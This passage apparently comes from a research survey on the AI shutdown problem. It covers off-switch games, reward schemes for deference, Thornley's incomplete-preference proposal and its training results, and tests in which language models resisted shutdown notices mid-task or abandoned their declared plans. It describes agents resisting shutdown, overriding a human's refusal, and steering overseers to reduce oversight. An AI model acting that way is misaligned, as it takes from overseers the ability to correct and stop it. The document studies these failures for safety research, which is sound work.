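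An assistant that re-plans would abandon a rule of always asking here. Once it sees legacy code, running the code is worth 1 on average. Asking is worth −0.5, because a human who expects the assistant to ask every time refuses on version 1.0, where the code works, and agrees on version 2.0, where it fails. The better pair of policies is stable, since neither side gains by changing only its own policy.

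Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three system versions, when the human knows only the first digit of her version number, the assistant always asks before running code. When she knows the full number, it runs one of the two types of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

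Letting the assistant send messages can also make it defer less. In some games, adding a single possible message changes the assistant from always deferring to almost never deferring. But if the assistant can report everything it has seen, it can always defer without loss, and the average payoff in the file-deletion game would be 2. These results assume one round, no penalty for asking questions and a rational human, so they show a separate way for deference to fail.

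### Asking and then ignoring the answer

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two more reasons why the robot might not defer, one of which is that it may not trust the answer. In an example from Stuart Russell, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. If Rob thinks the booking is worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with all values equally likely, booking outright is worth 10 and asking first is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking outright is worth 40 and asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

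Now suppose Alice's answer is misleading with probability e. Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying or deceiving herself. In the second case, asking and doing what she says is worth 40.5 − 41e. If e is above about 1.2%, Rob books the hotel without asking.

Neth distinguishes deferring to Alice, which commits the robot to acting on her answer, from only listening to her, which lets it choose again afterwards. If her answers are misleading 2% of the time, deferring is worth 39.7 and listening is worth 40, because when Rob only listens, he will book the hotel whatever she says. Even after a "no", he expects the booking to be worth about 2.8 to her. A robot that is free to re-plan may therefore ask, hear a refusal and go ahead anyway. This is worse than the failures in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, because the robot does what the human told it not to do.

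The other reason is that a robot may prefer not to learn. The case for asking relies on a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good that free information never makes an expected utility maximiser expect to do worse. The theorem can fail for agents that give extra weight to the worst outcomes, use ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers, or aren't certain they will update by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so real agents will approximate it. Neth argues that any chance of updating wrongly makes it rational to refuse free information in some situations. Like a sophisticated agent, a robot that expects to mishandle Alice's answer therefore has a reason not to hear it.

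The argument for letting a robot overrule an instruction that is probably mistaken relies on the robot's probabilities being reasonable. If p is 0.99 and the human errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 0.89 and acting is worth 0.98, so the human does better by her own standards with a robot that doesn't wait. Neth accepts that such a robot is acting rationally. But suppose only 70% of the actions that the robot rates at 0.99 are really good. Then acting is worth 0.4 and waiting is worth 0.6, but the robot still calculates 0.98 for acting and 0.89 for waiting, so it acts.

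This robot stops deferring when it is confident and wrong, which is when an off switch matters most. Making the robot uncertain about human preferences was meant to spare designers from specifying the right reward function. Neth replies that they now have to specify the right prior probabilities, which is presumably just as hard. The commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* similarly thinks that the danger comes from a wrong model of human behaviour or values, and that human mistakes are mostly harmless if the robot knows how people err.

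### Obedience and good judgement

Carey and Everitt give separate definitions for an agent that follows shutdown instructions and one that knows when to shut down. Their example is a chatbot that maximises the time a user spends talking to it. It might manipulate her into continuing, or open a new window after she tells it to stop. To count as *shutdown instructable*, an agent must meet three conditions:

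- *Obedience*: the agent shuts down whenever the human requests it.
- *Vigilance*: the agent ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she would expect to be worse off if it continued.
- *Caution*: shutting the agent down leaves the human no worse off than a neutral baseline, on average. Without this condition, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

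Together these guarantee that the human's expected utility is at least zero. A *shutdown-aligned* agent shuts down whenever it should, whether or not the human tells it to. The chatbot could meet this definition by manipulating the user, working out what she really wants and then doing the opposite of what she says.

The difference matters if the human changes her mind. Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to *non-obstruction*, which means that the human does at least as well as she would if the agent shut down, even if her preferences and behaviour change, as long as the change doesn't make her less vigilant. A shutdown-aligned agent can lack this property.

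A CIRL robot aims at alignment. Carey and Everitt show that it is aligned if it knows the human's values and what she has observed, if it controls its own shutdown, and if she never requests an unnecessary one. They also prove that, under certain conditions, an aligned agent has to obey the requests it can expect to receive. One condition is that whenever the human requests shutdown or is not vigilant, the agent still thinks shutting down might be best. Learning can remove this uncertainty, and the robot then no longer has to obey to be aligned.

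So Carey and Everitt's snapshot of a single step doesn't settle what happens at later steps. In the two-task example, the robot is uncertain enough to defer at the first snapshot but not at the second. Caution can also lapse if an agent that nobody depends on at step 1 is running an electricity network by step 50. Vigilance depends on what the agent will actually do later, so a human who correctly reads a naive agent's current plan can still fail to request a shutdown that she needs.

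Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises reward subject to all three conditions. Obedience and vigilance have to hold with probability one, so the agent can't make up for a failure on one history by doing better on another. Caution only has to hold on average, so an agent that re-solves the problem partway through could violate it in the same way that Haviv's agent exceeded its cap. The algorithm needs the human's true utility function to define vigilance and caution. They acknowledge that a designer who had that function could simply build an agent to maximise it.

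### Paying the agent to defer

Nayebi makes deference independent of the agent's uncertainty by rewarding it directly. The deference utility is +1 if the agent waits for approval and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off. The agent maximises a weighted sum of this and the other four utilities. Write w₁ to w₅ for the weights on deference, the off switch, truthfulness, avoiding irreversible effects and the task, in decreasing order. Let B be the largest size of the task utility and c the smallest penalty, above zero, for an irreversible effect. The one-round theorem then requires

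w₁ > w₃ + w₄/2 + B·w₅

w₃ > w₄/2 + B·w₅

w₄ > 2B·w₅ / c

With B and c both equal to 1, the weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 satisfy these conditions. Suppose the agent faces the choice between +1 and −1 with p = 0.99. Counting only deference and the task, waiting is worth 7 + 0.99 = 7.99 and acting is worth −7 + 0.98 = −6.02. Waiting is better by 14.01, and only 0.01 of that depends on the agent's beliefs about the task. The agent can't be made to stop waiting by further evidence, a small penalty for asking, a fallible human or private information.

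This agent defers to the human even when it has good reason to overrule them. In the self-driving car example, it would wait for the toddler's approval. Nayebi also proves that an agent can be fully corrigible and still do harm, for example if the human approves everything it proposes.

If the agent learns its utilities imperfectly, the one-round theorem limits the probability of failure to C · ε. Here ε is the planning error plus four times the largest error in the learned total utility, and C is the sum of the reciprocals of three safety margins. With the weights above, the margins are 1, 3 and 1, so C is 7/3. The total utility of a round can range from −20 to 12, but ε has to be below about 0.0043 to guarantee a failure rate below 1%, and even then the guarantee holds only on average.

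### Rewards for deferring in later rounds

Over many rounds, each margin must also exceed the most the agent could gain later by changing its action, so the discount factor γ must be below 1/9. Nayebi's appendix gives a limit of 1/3 when c is 1, but derives it by raising w₄ without raising the three weights that must stay above it. For larger values of γ, Nayebi suggests clipping the reward. If clipping keeps each round's reward between −R and R, a margin can be at most 2R, while the later rewards can differ by up to 2Rγ/(1 − γ), so γ would still have to be below 1/2.

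The restriction is needed because the reward for deferring can give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown. With the same weights and γ = 0.9, suppose the deference utility is zero after a shutdown. The human will switch the agent off for good if it asks about its current action, but she would approve everything it proposed in the next nine rounds. By acting once without approval, the agent loses 14 in deference utility and up to 8 in penalties for interfering with the switch and for irreversible effects. But it can then earn 7 for deferring in each of the next nine rounds, which is worth 38.6 after discounting. It therefore bypasses the human to collect those later rewards. An agent that chose its whole policy at the start would do the same, so re-planning isn't the cause.

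In a revised version from February 2026, Nayebi adds a penalty for changing the agent's own utilities or weights, or for getting people to change them. The penalty uses the stepwise inaction baseline, so it also discourages the agent from blocking a change that people would have made anyway. Armstrong's agent evaded a penalty with this baseline by building a subagent. Nayebi's multi-round theorem avoids that problem by assuming that every subagent inherits the agent's utilities. Nayebi also writes that the results are not a turn-key solution for current language models.

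A designer could instead have the agent choose each action by the current round's utility alone. The one-round theorem would then apply at every step, even after unlikely histories, and later rewards for deferring would no longer affect the agent's choices. With the errors above, the chance of failure would be at most 1% per round, or 10% over ten rounds, instead of growing exponentially. As with Hudson's transformed goal, any long-range planning would have to be built into the estimate of the task's value.

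## Incomplete preferences and the willingness to be shut down

The agents in the previous sections could rank any two outcomes or count them as exactly equal. The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks this is a large part of why shutdown is hard to ensure. He proposes agents that have no preference between an early shutdown and a late one, even if one of them is made slightly better.

### Six premises about a button

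Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives an agent three actions. It can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. The actions change only the probability of a press, and a press shuts the agent down at once. His First Theorem has six premises:

- *Option set independence*: the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
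- *Backward induction*: the agent predicts what it will choose at the next step, or get without choosing, and uses those predictions to evaluate its present actions.
- *Indifference to attempted button manipulation*: if two episodes differ only in whether the agent tried to manipulate the button, it is indifferent between them.
- *Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries*: moving probability between two prospects that the agent is indifferent between makes no difference to it.
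- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Better chances*: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y.

An agent that meets all six conditions will reliably try to prevent the button press if it prefers what it expects without one, and to cause the press if it prefers what it expects after one. The backward induction condition means that the agent treats each action as a gamble between these two prospects, and the better chances condition means that it picks the action most likely to bring about the one it prefers.

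The second premise is sophisticated choice, which means that the agent evaluates its actions by what it predicts it will do, not by what it plans to do. Thornley sees little hope in dropping this premise, because he says an agent without it wouldn't think even one step ahead and so could hardly be useful. That inference seems hasty. A Q-learning agent looks ahead without predicting interruptions, which is why it left the off switch alone in Langlois and Everitt's grid world. A naive agent can also plan many steps ahead while predicting its own choices wrongly.

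A resolute agent may satisfy backward induction, since it can correctly predict that it will keep to its plan. But it violates a background assumption of Thornley's framework, that an agent never takes an action when it prefers another available one. Resoluteness helps only if the agent already has a plan that leaves the button alone. If it first makes a plan when it faces the button, it will plan to prevent the button from being pressed.

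Thornley also considers training agents to dislike manipulating the button, which would violate the third premise. He doubts that anyone could confirm that this aversion was general and strong enough, because manipulation is a complex concept and people are poor at predicting what trained systems will do. He thinks utility indifference, which violates the first premise, shows some promise, but he points to the problems that Soares and colleagues found with it.

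### Why exact ties are not enough

The First Theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference about whether people press the button. Thornley's Second Theorem shows why such agents are rare if their preferences are *complete*, meaning that for every pair of options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

His example is an agent that discovers facts. It has a short run or a long run, finds between 0 and 5 facts, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. Suppose it is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 2. It prefers a long run with 3 facts to a long run with 2, so it must prefer the long run with 3 facts to the short run with 3. For each short run, there can therefore be at most one long run that leaves the agent indifferent. This means it can be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 pairs of a short run and a long run.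 In the other 30 or more, it has a preference about when it shuts down.

A *preferential gap* is a lack of preference between two options that remains when one of them is slightly improved. In Thornley's example, someone might have no preference between careers as an accountant and a clown at certain salaries, and still have none if one job paid a dollar more. With gaps like this, the fact-finder could lack a preference in all 36 pairs and still always want more facts.

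The Third Theorem concerns agents that must sacrifice something to manipulate the button. If an agent with complete preferences is ever willing to accept less now for more later, in some cases it will also sacrifice something now to prevent or cause a later press. The more patient it is, the more it will sacrifice. Thornley expects an agent with no patience to look as if it were "flailing wildly". Hudson's transformed goal has a discount factor of 0, but it avoids this problem because the estimate of each action's value includes the long-range planning.

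### Preferences only between runs of the same length

In *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution*, Thornley proposes giving up completeness. The agent should have preferences between many pairs of runs that end at the same time, but no preference between any two runs that end at different times. He calls this condition POST, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a *trajectory* is one complete run. He defines preferences by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it reliably chooses X, and lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses each.

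If an agent satisfies POST and knows exactly what its actions will lead to, it picks a run length at random and then does as well as it can within that length. In most real situations, though, the agent can only change the odds of an early shutdown. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proves that POST and some further conditions imply *neutrality*, which roughly means that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability from one length to another. More exactly, suppose two options leave the same lengths possible. If one option is better given some length and at least as good given every other, the agent chooses it, however the two options affect the odds of each length.

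For example, in a test question from a later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a 2026 paper on training such agents, a language model is drafting a speech for a mayor. It can leave its shutdown time to chance or spend effort making a late shutdown more likely, which lowers the quality of the speech.

| | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
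| Leave the odds alone | 60% | 4 | 9 | 6.0 |
| Pay to change them | 30% | 3 | 8 | 6.5 |

A model that maximises its expected score accepts a 1-point deduction, but a neutral model doesn't, because the deduction lowers its score whether the shutdown comes early or late.

Neutrality doesn't determine whether the agent will resist shutdown when resisting uses none of its resources. Thornley therefore adds that people have to make sure preventing or causing a shutdown always uses at least a little of the agent's resources. He thinks they can do this, since resistance normally takes time, energy or computing power.

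### When repeated choices fill the gaps

An agent with gaps in its preferences can harm itself by choosing one step at a time. Suppose the fact-finder starts work at noon and will stop at either 1 pm or 5 pm. It can spend the first hour on a quick search or on preparing a longer project.

| What it does | Stops at | Facts found |
|---|---|---|
| Quick search | 1 pm | 5 |
| Prepares, then stops | 1 pm | 1 |
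| Prepares, then carries on | 5 pm | 8 |

The agent prefers the first row to the second, and has no preference between the third row and either of the others. If it tosses a coin at noon and another at 1 pm, it will stop with only one fact a quarter of the time, although it could have stopped at the same moment with five facts.

The agent can avoid this by never stopping at 1 pm once it has prepared. But then it reliably chooses to carry on, which by Thornley's definition is a preference for the later shutdown. Critics of the proposal call this *trammelling*. As the agent faces more choices and avoids more bad combinations, the gaps in its preferences fill in, until it behaves as though its preferences were complete. The theorems about complete preferences would then apply to it again.

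### Dynamic Strong Maximality

John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that agents with incomplete preferences end up with dominated strategies. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen responds that an agent can avoid such strategies without completing its preferences. He thinks their argument assumes a short-sighted agent that keeps what it has unless it prefers an alternative.

He proposes a rule called *Dynamic Strong Maximality*. The agent first finds the plans that are acceptable to it now, which excludes any plan worse than another available one. It may then pick any of these that wasn't worse than another of them at an earlier point. This second step only chooses between plans that the agent now ranks equally or doesn't rank against each other, so the rule never makes the agent act against its present preferences.

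At 1 pm, stopping with one fact and carrying on are both acceptable in themselves. But judged from noon, preparing and then stopping is worse than the quick search. To avoid that outcome, the agent has to remember the quick search even though it can no longer choose it. Hammond's principle forbids using such information, but storing it is easy. Haviv's agent needed something similar when it carried a residual cap forward.

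Petersen calls an agent *invulnerable* if it never accepts a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain. His results assume that the agent's preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference, and they cover all three ways of choosing over time.

- A *naive* agent that follows the rule is invulnerable if it knows what each action leads to. A plan that it accepts now stays acceptable later, and any continuation that it accepts later was acceptable at the start. Petersen extends this to uncertain outcomes, provided that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.
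- A *sophisticated* agent doesn't need that proviso. It does need the new rule, because Petersen shows that an older version without the memory can leave it with a worse result than it could have had.
- A *resolute* agent is the easiest case, because it never carries out a plan that was worse than another from an earlier point of view. Petersen leaves out the formal proof.

The proviso for naive agents excludes the overseer in the deployment example, who predicts what the agent will do. The result for sophisticated agents covers her, but it guarantees only the best plan that the agent can carry out, which is worth 0 in that example.

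Petersen also considers agents that don't know all their future choices. He proves that no gaps fill in when a new choice involves only outcomes the agent already knew were available. New outcomes can fill some gaps. Suppose the fact-finder prepares at noon, certain that it will run until 5 pm, and then unexpectedly gets a chance to stop with one fact. It turned down 5 facts for the same stopping time, so under an extended version of the rule, it should carry on.

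Outcomes can be sorted into classes so that the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class but none in different classes. Petersen proves that the number of outcomes open to arbitrary choice never falls below the number of classes, however many new choices appear. In Thornley's proposal, each possible shutdown time forms a class, and the best run of each length always stays open. With ten possible shutdown times, at least ten options therefore remain open. The proof assumes that preference and comparability are both transitive and that no chance events occur.

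The bound protects the best run of each length. In the example, those are 5 facts by 1 pm and 8 facts by 5 pm. But at 1 pm, an agent that has prepared can no longer achieve the 5-fact run. An overseer who wants to stop an agent halfway through a long project will usually face this problem, because the agent would have worked differently if it had expected to stop early.

### Does picking a plan at random count?

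Petersen argues that when the agent knows its possible choices in advance, following the rule doesn't trammel it at all. At noon, both "search quickly and stop" and "prepare and carry on" are permissible, and the agent picks one arbitrarily. It then follows its plan predictably, but Petersen sees no cause for concern in that. He compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but its choice was still arbitrary.

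Wentworth replied that this only moves the trammelling to time zero. The agent somehow picks one of the permissible plans, and from then on acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. People may not know in advance which preferences those will be, but this doesn't help the person holding the shutdown button. If the agent has picked a plan in which nobody presses the button, it may stop people from pressing it. Wentworth said the agent's behavior after it picks a plan matters for shutdown, not which plans were permissible beforehand.

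Petersen answered that permissibility beforehand matters because it shows whether the agent minds moving probability between shutdown times. If only one shutdown time were permissible, the agent would want to make it more likely. If several are, it has no such reason. He agreed that safe shutdown also requires Thornley's other conditions, in particular the rule against giving something up to change the odds. He also pointed out that a single choice doesn't reveal a preference, because the same agent might choose differently if it faced the same options again.

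A second critic raised a different sequence. The agent chooses between A and B, and can later exchange B for A+, which is better than A but not comparable with B. An agent that sees the whole sequence will always choose B over A at the first step, because B gives it the option of A+. If A and A+ are runs without a shutdown and B passes through one, the agent might accept or arrange a temporary shutdown to come back in a better position. Petersen replied that the agent can still end with either B or A+, so it has no reason to shift probability from one to the other. The critic accepted that this might not be trammelling in Petersen's sense, but thought the agent would still steer towards or away from shutdown.

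Wentworth later put his question in terms of behaviour alone. An overseer wants an agent that refuses to spend resources on changing whether people press the button, but does spend them on doing better whether or not they press it. Anyone who inferred the agent's preferences from those choices would have to conclude that the preferences had a gap. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* presents what Wentworth took from the exchange. He and Petersen left open whether agents that follow the rule keep this gap in their behaviour, however capable they are and however rich their environment is. Petersen saw his bound as a reason for optimism, but said he hadn't yet worked out how his rule combines with Thornley's conditions.

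Thornley's own answer doesn't depend on what counts as trammelling. He accepts that agents avoiding dominated plans may act as though they had filled some gaps in their preferences. But trammelling only fills gaps and doesn't reverse preferences the agent already has. If resisting shutdown makes things worse given every possible run length, a neutral agent already prefers not to resist, and no series of choices will change that.

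Thornley considers how trammelling might still interfere: the fact-finder, having learned to choose "carry on with 8 facts" over "stop with 1", might then give something up for a better chance of carrying on. He replies that this would happen only if the agent first faced a sure choice between the two outcomes, giving every other outcome a probability of zero, and later treated some of those other outcomes as possible. An agent that updates by Bayes' rule and never rules out anything possible wouldn't do this. He called the argument new and said he wasn't yet confident in it.

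It also relies on resistance being worse at every length, and Wentworth had described how that could fail. He pictured the agent as two parties, one that cares about runs with a shutdown and one that cares about runs without. They could trade by agreeing to cause a press of the shutdown button where that is worth most to the first party and to prevent one where that is worth most to the second.

Suppose a coin is about to be tossed and, unless the agent interferes, early and late shutdown are equally likely whatever the result. After heads, an early shutdown is worth 10 and a late one 0, and after tails the values are reversed. Without interference, each shutdown time is therefore worth 5 on average. But after seeing the coin, the agent can give up 1 unit of value to make the more valuable time 90% likely. If it plans to do this after both heads and tails, the overall chance of an early shutdown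 stays at 50%, while the average value of each shutdown time rises to 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−1) = 8. Before the toss, a neutral agent therefore prefers the plan that interferes with its shutdown.

Once the coin has landed heads, however, interfering gives the agent 9 instead of 10 if the shutdown comes early, and −1 instead of 0 if it comes late. Both are worse, so a neutral agent that re-plans leaves the button alone. A resolute agent interferes, because that was its plan. A sophisticated agent foresees that it won't follow the plan, and would give something up before the toss to install a device that interferes automatically. Petersen had asked Wentworth for an example of a commitment that the agent would strictly prefer to make, and this is one for a neutral agent. Neutrality at each step therefore doesn't guarantee neutrality over whole plans, and here re-planning makes the agent safer unless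 it can bind itself first.

### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward scheme for producing such agents. They call it DReST, for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories". The agent goes through the same small maze many times, collecting coins, and earns less for a run length that it has already chosen often. In run number i, a coin of value c earns

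λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, n is how often the agent has already chosen the current length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect at that length. Dividing by m makes the best short run and the best long run equally rewarding at the start. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the long run in eight of its first ten attempts. In the eleventh, the best long run earns 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 and the best short run earns 0.9⁻³ ≈ 1.37. The maze looks the same every time, so an agent with no memory of earlier runs can't alternate between lengths and does best by choosing at random.

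Two measures track the result, with P(l) as the probability that the agent's run has length l:

Neutrality = −Σ P(l) · log₂ P(l)

Usefulness = Σ P(l) · (coins expected at length l) / (most coins possible at length l)

With two lengths to choose from, an agent's neutrality is 1 if it chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Its usefulness is 1 if it collects as much as possible at whichever length it chooses. Thornley and colleagues found that simple agents learned to be both neutral and useful.

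In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them in unseen mazes. They averaged the results over five training runs.

| Agent | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.769 | 0.742 |

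The gain in usefulness surprised Cullen and colleagues, who suspect that random choice kept the DReST agents from memorising particular mazes. The ordinary agents did better in the training mazes but worse in new ones. The DReST agents had to repeat each maze 32 times, which might have slowed their learning, but they overtook the ordinary agents on new mazes within the first 10 million of 100 million training steps.

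They also trained a small language model on multiple-choice questions about coins and run lengths. It reached a neutrality of 0.966 and always picked the best option for its chosen length. In 100 further questions, the model could raise its expected reward by influencing a human overseer in a way that reduced oversight. It did so 47% of the time, compared with 91% for a model trained in the ordinary way. On its own, the 47% figure is weak evidence of neutrality, since a model answering at random would do the same about 50% of the time.

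The later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* has a better test. It uses two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 500 questions like the one about the mayor's speech, although the models had trained only on choices whose outcomes were certain.

| Model | Average probability of paying to change the odds | Share of questions where paying is the likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 0.620 | 59.4% |
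| Qwen after training | 0.297 | 0.6% |
| Llama before training | 0.418 | 53.0% |
| Llama after training | 0.227 | 0.0% |

The probabilities end well below one half, so the models haven't just become more random. They are still far from neutral in Thornley's sense, which requires the agent never to pay. A model that sampled its answers and paid at Qwen's average rate would pay at least once in ten such choices 97% of the time. Always taking the most likely answer would nearly eliminate paying, but the model would then no longer choose at random between run lengths, as the training intended.

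None of these tests shows whether neutrality survives re-planning. Each language-model test was a single question, and for the later models the researchers read off the probability of each answer. The maze agents chose a move at every step, but they followed a fixed policy and received no new information or shutdown request partway through. Cullen and colleagues' planned next steps include *Terminal-Bench* and similar tests of longer computer tasks. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a way to turn any recorded run of an agent into a shutdown test.

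Longer tasks could expose a problem that doesn't show up in single questions. POST requires the agent to pick a length at random once and then pursue it. Suppose an agent instead picks again whenever it gets the chance to extend its run, with a 50% chance of extending each time, and can't undo an extension. After five chances, it will have extended its run 97% of the time, compared with 50% for an agent that picks once and keeps to the result. Neutrality about length therefore requires some resoluteness, or at least a memory of what the agent has already decided.

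### Shutdown requests and lost performance

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions both the theorem and the proposed solution. He asks whether the theorem supports the claim that it would be hard to stop an agent from causing an existential catastrophe. He thinks the theorem describes what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it to do anything. He gives the example of his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but prefers to drop it once Thorstad tells him to.

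Thorstad therefore adds a step in which a person may ask the agent to shut down before it decides what to do about the button. The request is evidence that carrying on may be dangerous, so the agent may now expect to do better by shutting down, as in the off-switch game. The request also becomes part of the agent's history. An agent that cares about human wishes won't be indifferent between defying a request and honouring one, so it violates the third premise. Thorstad argues that Thornley would need to show that agents will be badly mistaken about human wishes or largely unconcerned with them, which is a much stronger claim than that they won't always do what people want.

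A shutdown request gives the agent evidence, but that evidence matters less as the agent becomes more confident in its own judgement, as it did for the robot in that game. A preference that appears only after the request also does nothing to stop the agent from preventing the request. A sophisticated dog that expects to obey has a reason to stay out of earshot, just as Everitt and colleagues' considering agent had a reason to walk around the user. Thorstad's own definition of the problem requires that an agent not try to prevent shutdown requests, so a conditional preference solves only half of it. A general concern for human wishes might solve the other half, but it would have to apply before anyone had expressed the wish. Cullen and colleagues intend POST as a backstop for agents whose training didn't produce that concern.

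Thorstad's second objection is that neutral agents perform badly. He compares them to someone who decides not to pay his taxes because he will wish he hadn't paid whether or not he goes to jail. This reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, a neutral agent does its best given each run length but ignores its power to change the length.

In a maze from *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run, or press a button that delays shutdown and collect one worth 4. An ordinary agent always presses the button and gets 4. A neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 3, yet both have a usefulness of 1. If the second coin were worth 100, the ordinary agent would average 100 and the neutral agent 51. With two possible run lengths, the neutral agent can lose up to half of the available value, and with ten it can lose up to nine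 tenths.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the ordinary meaning of usefulness. They chose it because an agent that maximised its expected coins would have to prefer longer runs, a preference they want to remove. They also expect the loss to be smaller outside the mazes. A neutral agent that can't choose its shutdown time directly should act like an expected utility maximiser that is certain it can't change the odds of each run length. It would still use its best estimate of those odds, so it could prepare for both an early and a late shutdown, which a safely interruptible agent doesn't do. They haven't yet tested how well such agents perform overall.

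Even then, the neutral model in the speech example gives up half a point of expected score by leaving the odds alone. Thorstad regards this loss as a safety tax that may not be justified if shutdown resistance is rare or easy to prevent. But the loss also depends on who sets the length of a run. If a longer run would produce a much better speech, the mayor's office can extend it, and the neutral model has no reason to stop them.

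## Language-model agents given new information mid-task

The neutral language models in Cullen and colleagues' tests answered one question at a time. In practice, a language-model agent usually receives an instruction, then takes a step, reads the result and decides what to do next, sometimes hundreds of times. It can re-plan at each step.

A trained language-model agent has a policy in the formal sense of a rule from histories to actions, because its network assigns a probability to each possible next action given the text in its input. Developers train the network on text, then make some kinds of response more likely by rewarding or penalising samples of its behaviour. They don't write down a utility function and solve for the best policy. Nobody has identified a utility function that the resulting rule maximises, so theorems about optimal policies don't guarantee how the agent will behave,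 and developers can only test it on a sample of histories.

The agent's *plan* is text that it writes and later reads, and this text can strongly affect what it does. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers moved the start of a model's reasoning from one decision in a small grid world to another and forced the model to act. Its action followed the transplanted reasoning. But an agent does not have to follow the plan it has written.

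The baseline proof's conditions are also doubtful here. The proof assumed a fixed utility function, but *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gave several Qwen3 models a standard questionnaire about smaller rewards now and larger ones later, and found no stable, coherent preferences between them. The proof also assumed perfect recall, but long tasks produce more text than a model can read at once, so the software around the model compresses the older parts. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, warns that this compression can silently delete safety constraints stated at the start, because they have no bearing on the task until the agent violates them.

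### A shutdown notice partway through a task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models resist being shut down mid-task. As Thorstad describes the study, thirteen leading models worked through a list of maths problems, running a command to fetch each one. Partway through, the model received a notice that its next use of the command would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

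The instructions described so far did not tell the models to accept shutdown. Adding that instruction reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the instructions added that it should shut down even if this interfered with its task. It fell to 2% only when the instructions put shutdown above any other instruction.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, built a similar test and read the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the model didn't comply, it typically wrote that it still had to finish the problems, and often that the notice might be part of a puzzle. With a plain instruction to allow shutdown, it complied at once in 84% of 1,000 runs. When the researchers stated that shutdown took precedence over everything else and explained that complying meant running the command again, compliance rose to 100%, and o3 and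 o4-mini also complied every time. Telling the models that they would be wiped and replaced made no difference. Under the original instructions, all three models complied if the notice came after they had submitted their answers.

The two groups differ over how much a developer can rely on instructions, though neither takes these results as evidence of a general drive to survive. In Rajamanoharan and Nanda's view, the original instructions asked for two things without ranking them, and the notice made the two incompatible. The starting instructions didn't determine what the agent should do after the notice, much as a some-optimal guarantee doesn't determine how an agent breaks a tie. On this reading the danger is of an accident, and the remedy is to state the ranking in advance. Schlatter and colleagues conclude that resistance can be hard to eliminate in some systems. Grok 4 still resisted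 in most runs when given a sentence that had worked for GPT-5, so a developer would have to test each model with each wording.

Both can be right. An agent that resists shutdown to finish its task behaves as theory predicts for an agent that values the task and places too little value on accepting shutdown. An explicit ranking fixes this for shutdown, but the agent may still remove other obstacles that nobody thought to mention. Zero failures in 1,000 runs in one environment is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3% in that environment. Thorstad questions what the shutdown theorem establishes and adds that the maths task involved no significant harm.

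### Plans that agents write and then leave

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write plans for web browsing, programming and simulated household tasks. Each model then worked one step at a time and could see its plan but was not forced to follow it. A run counted as following the plan if every checkable step happened in the stated order, even with other actions in between. The share of runs that followed the plan ranged from 12%, for Gemma 4 on programming, to 68%, for DeepSeek-V4 on one set of web tasks.

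On another set of web tasks, Qwen3.6 kept to 62% of its shortest plans but only 4% of those with more than ten steps. Part of this gap is expected because each extra step is another chance to deviate. An agent that carries out each step with probability 0.9 completes a three-step plan 73% of the time and a twelve-step plan 28% of the time, so a low figure for long plans doesn't mean that the agent ignores them.

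Leaving a plan can also be sensible when a step reveals something unexpected. Oota and colleagues therefore compared these agents with ones whose software enforced the structure of the plan. With enforcement, success rose from 48% to 92% on the household tasks and from 36% to 44% on programming. Part of the household gain may come from extra attempts, since the method that did best there carries out several plans separately and keeps the most promising result. Another method rewrites the remaining plan after each step where necessary, so an agent can depart from its first plan even when the software enforces a structure.

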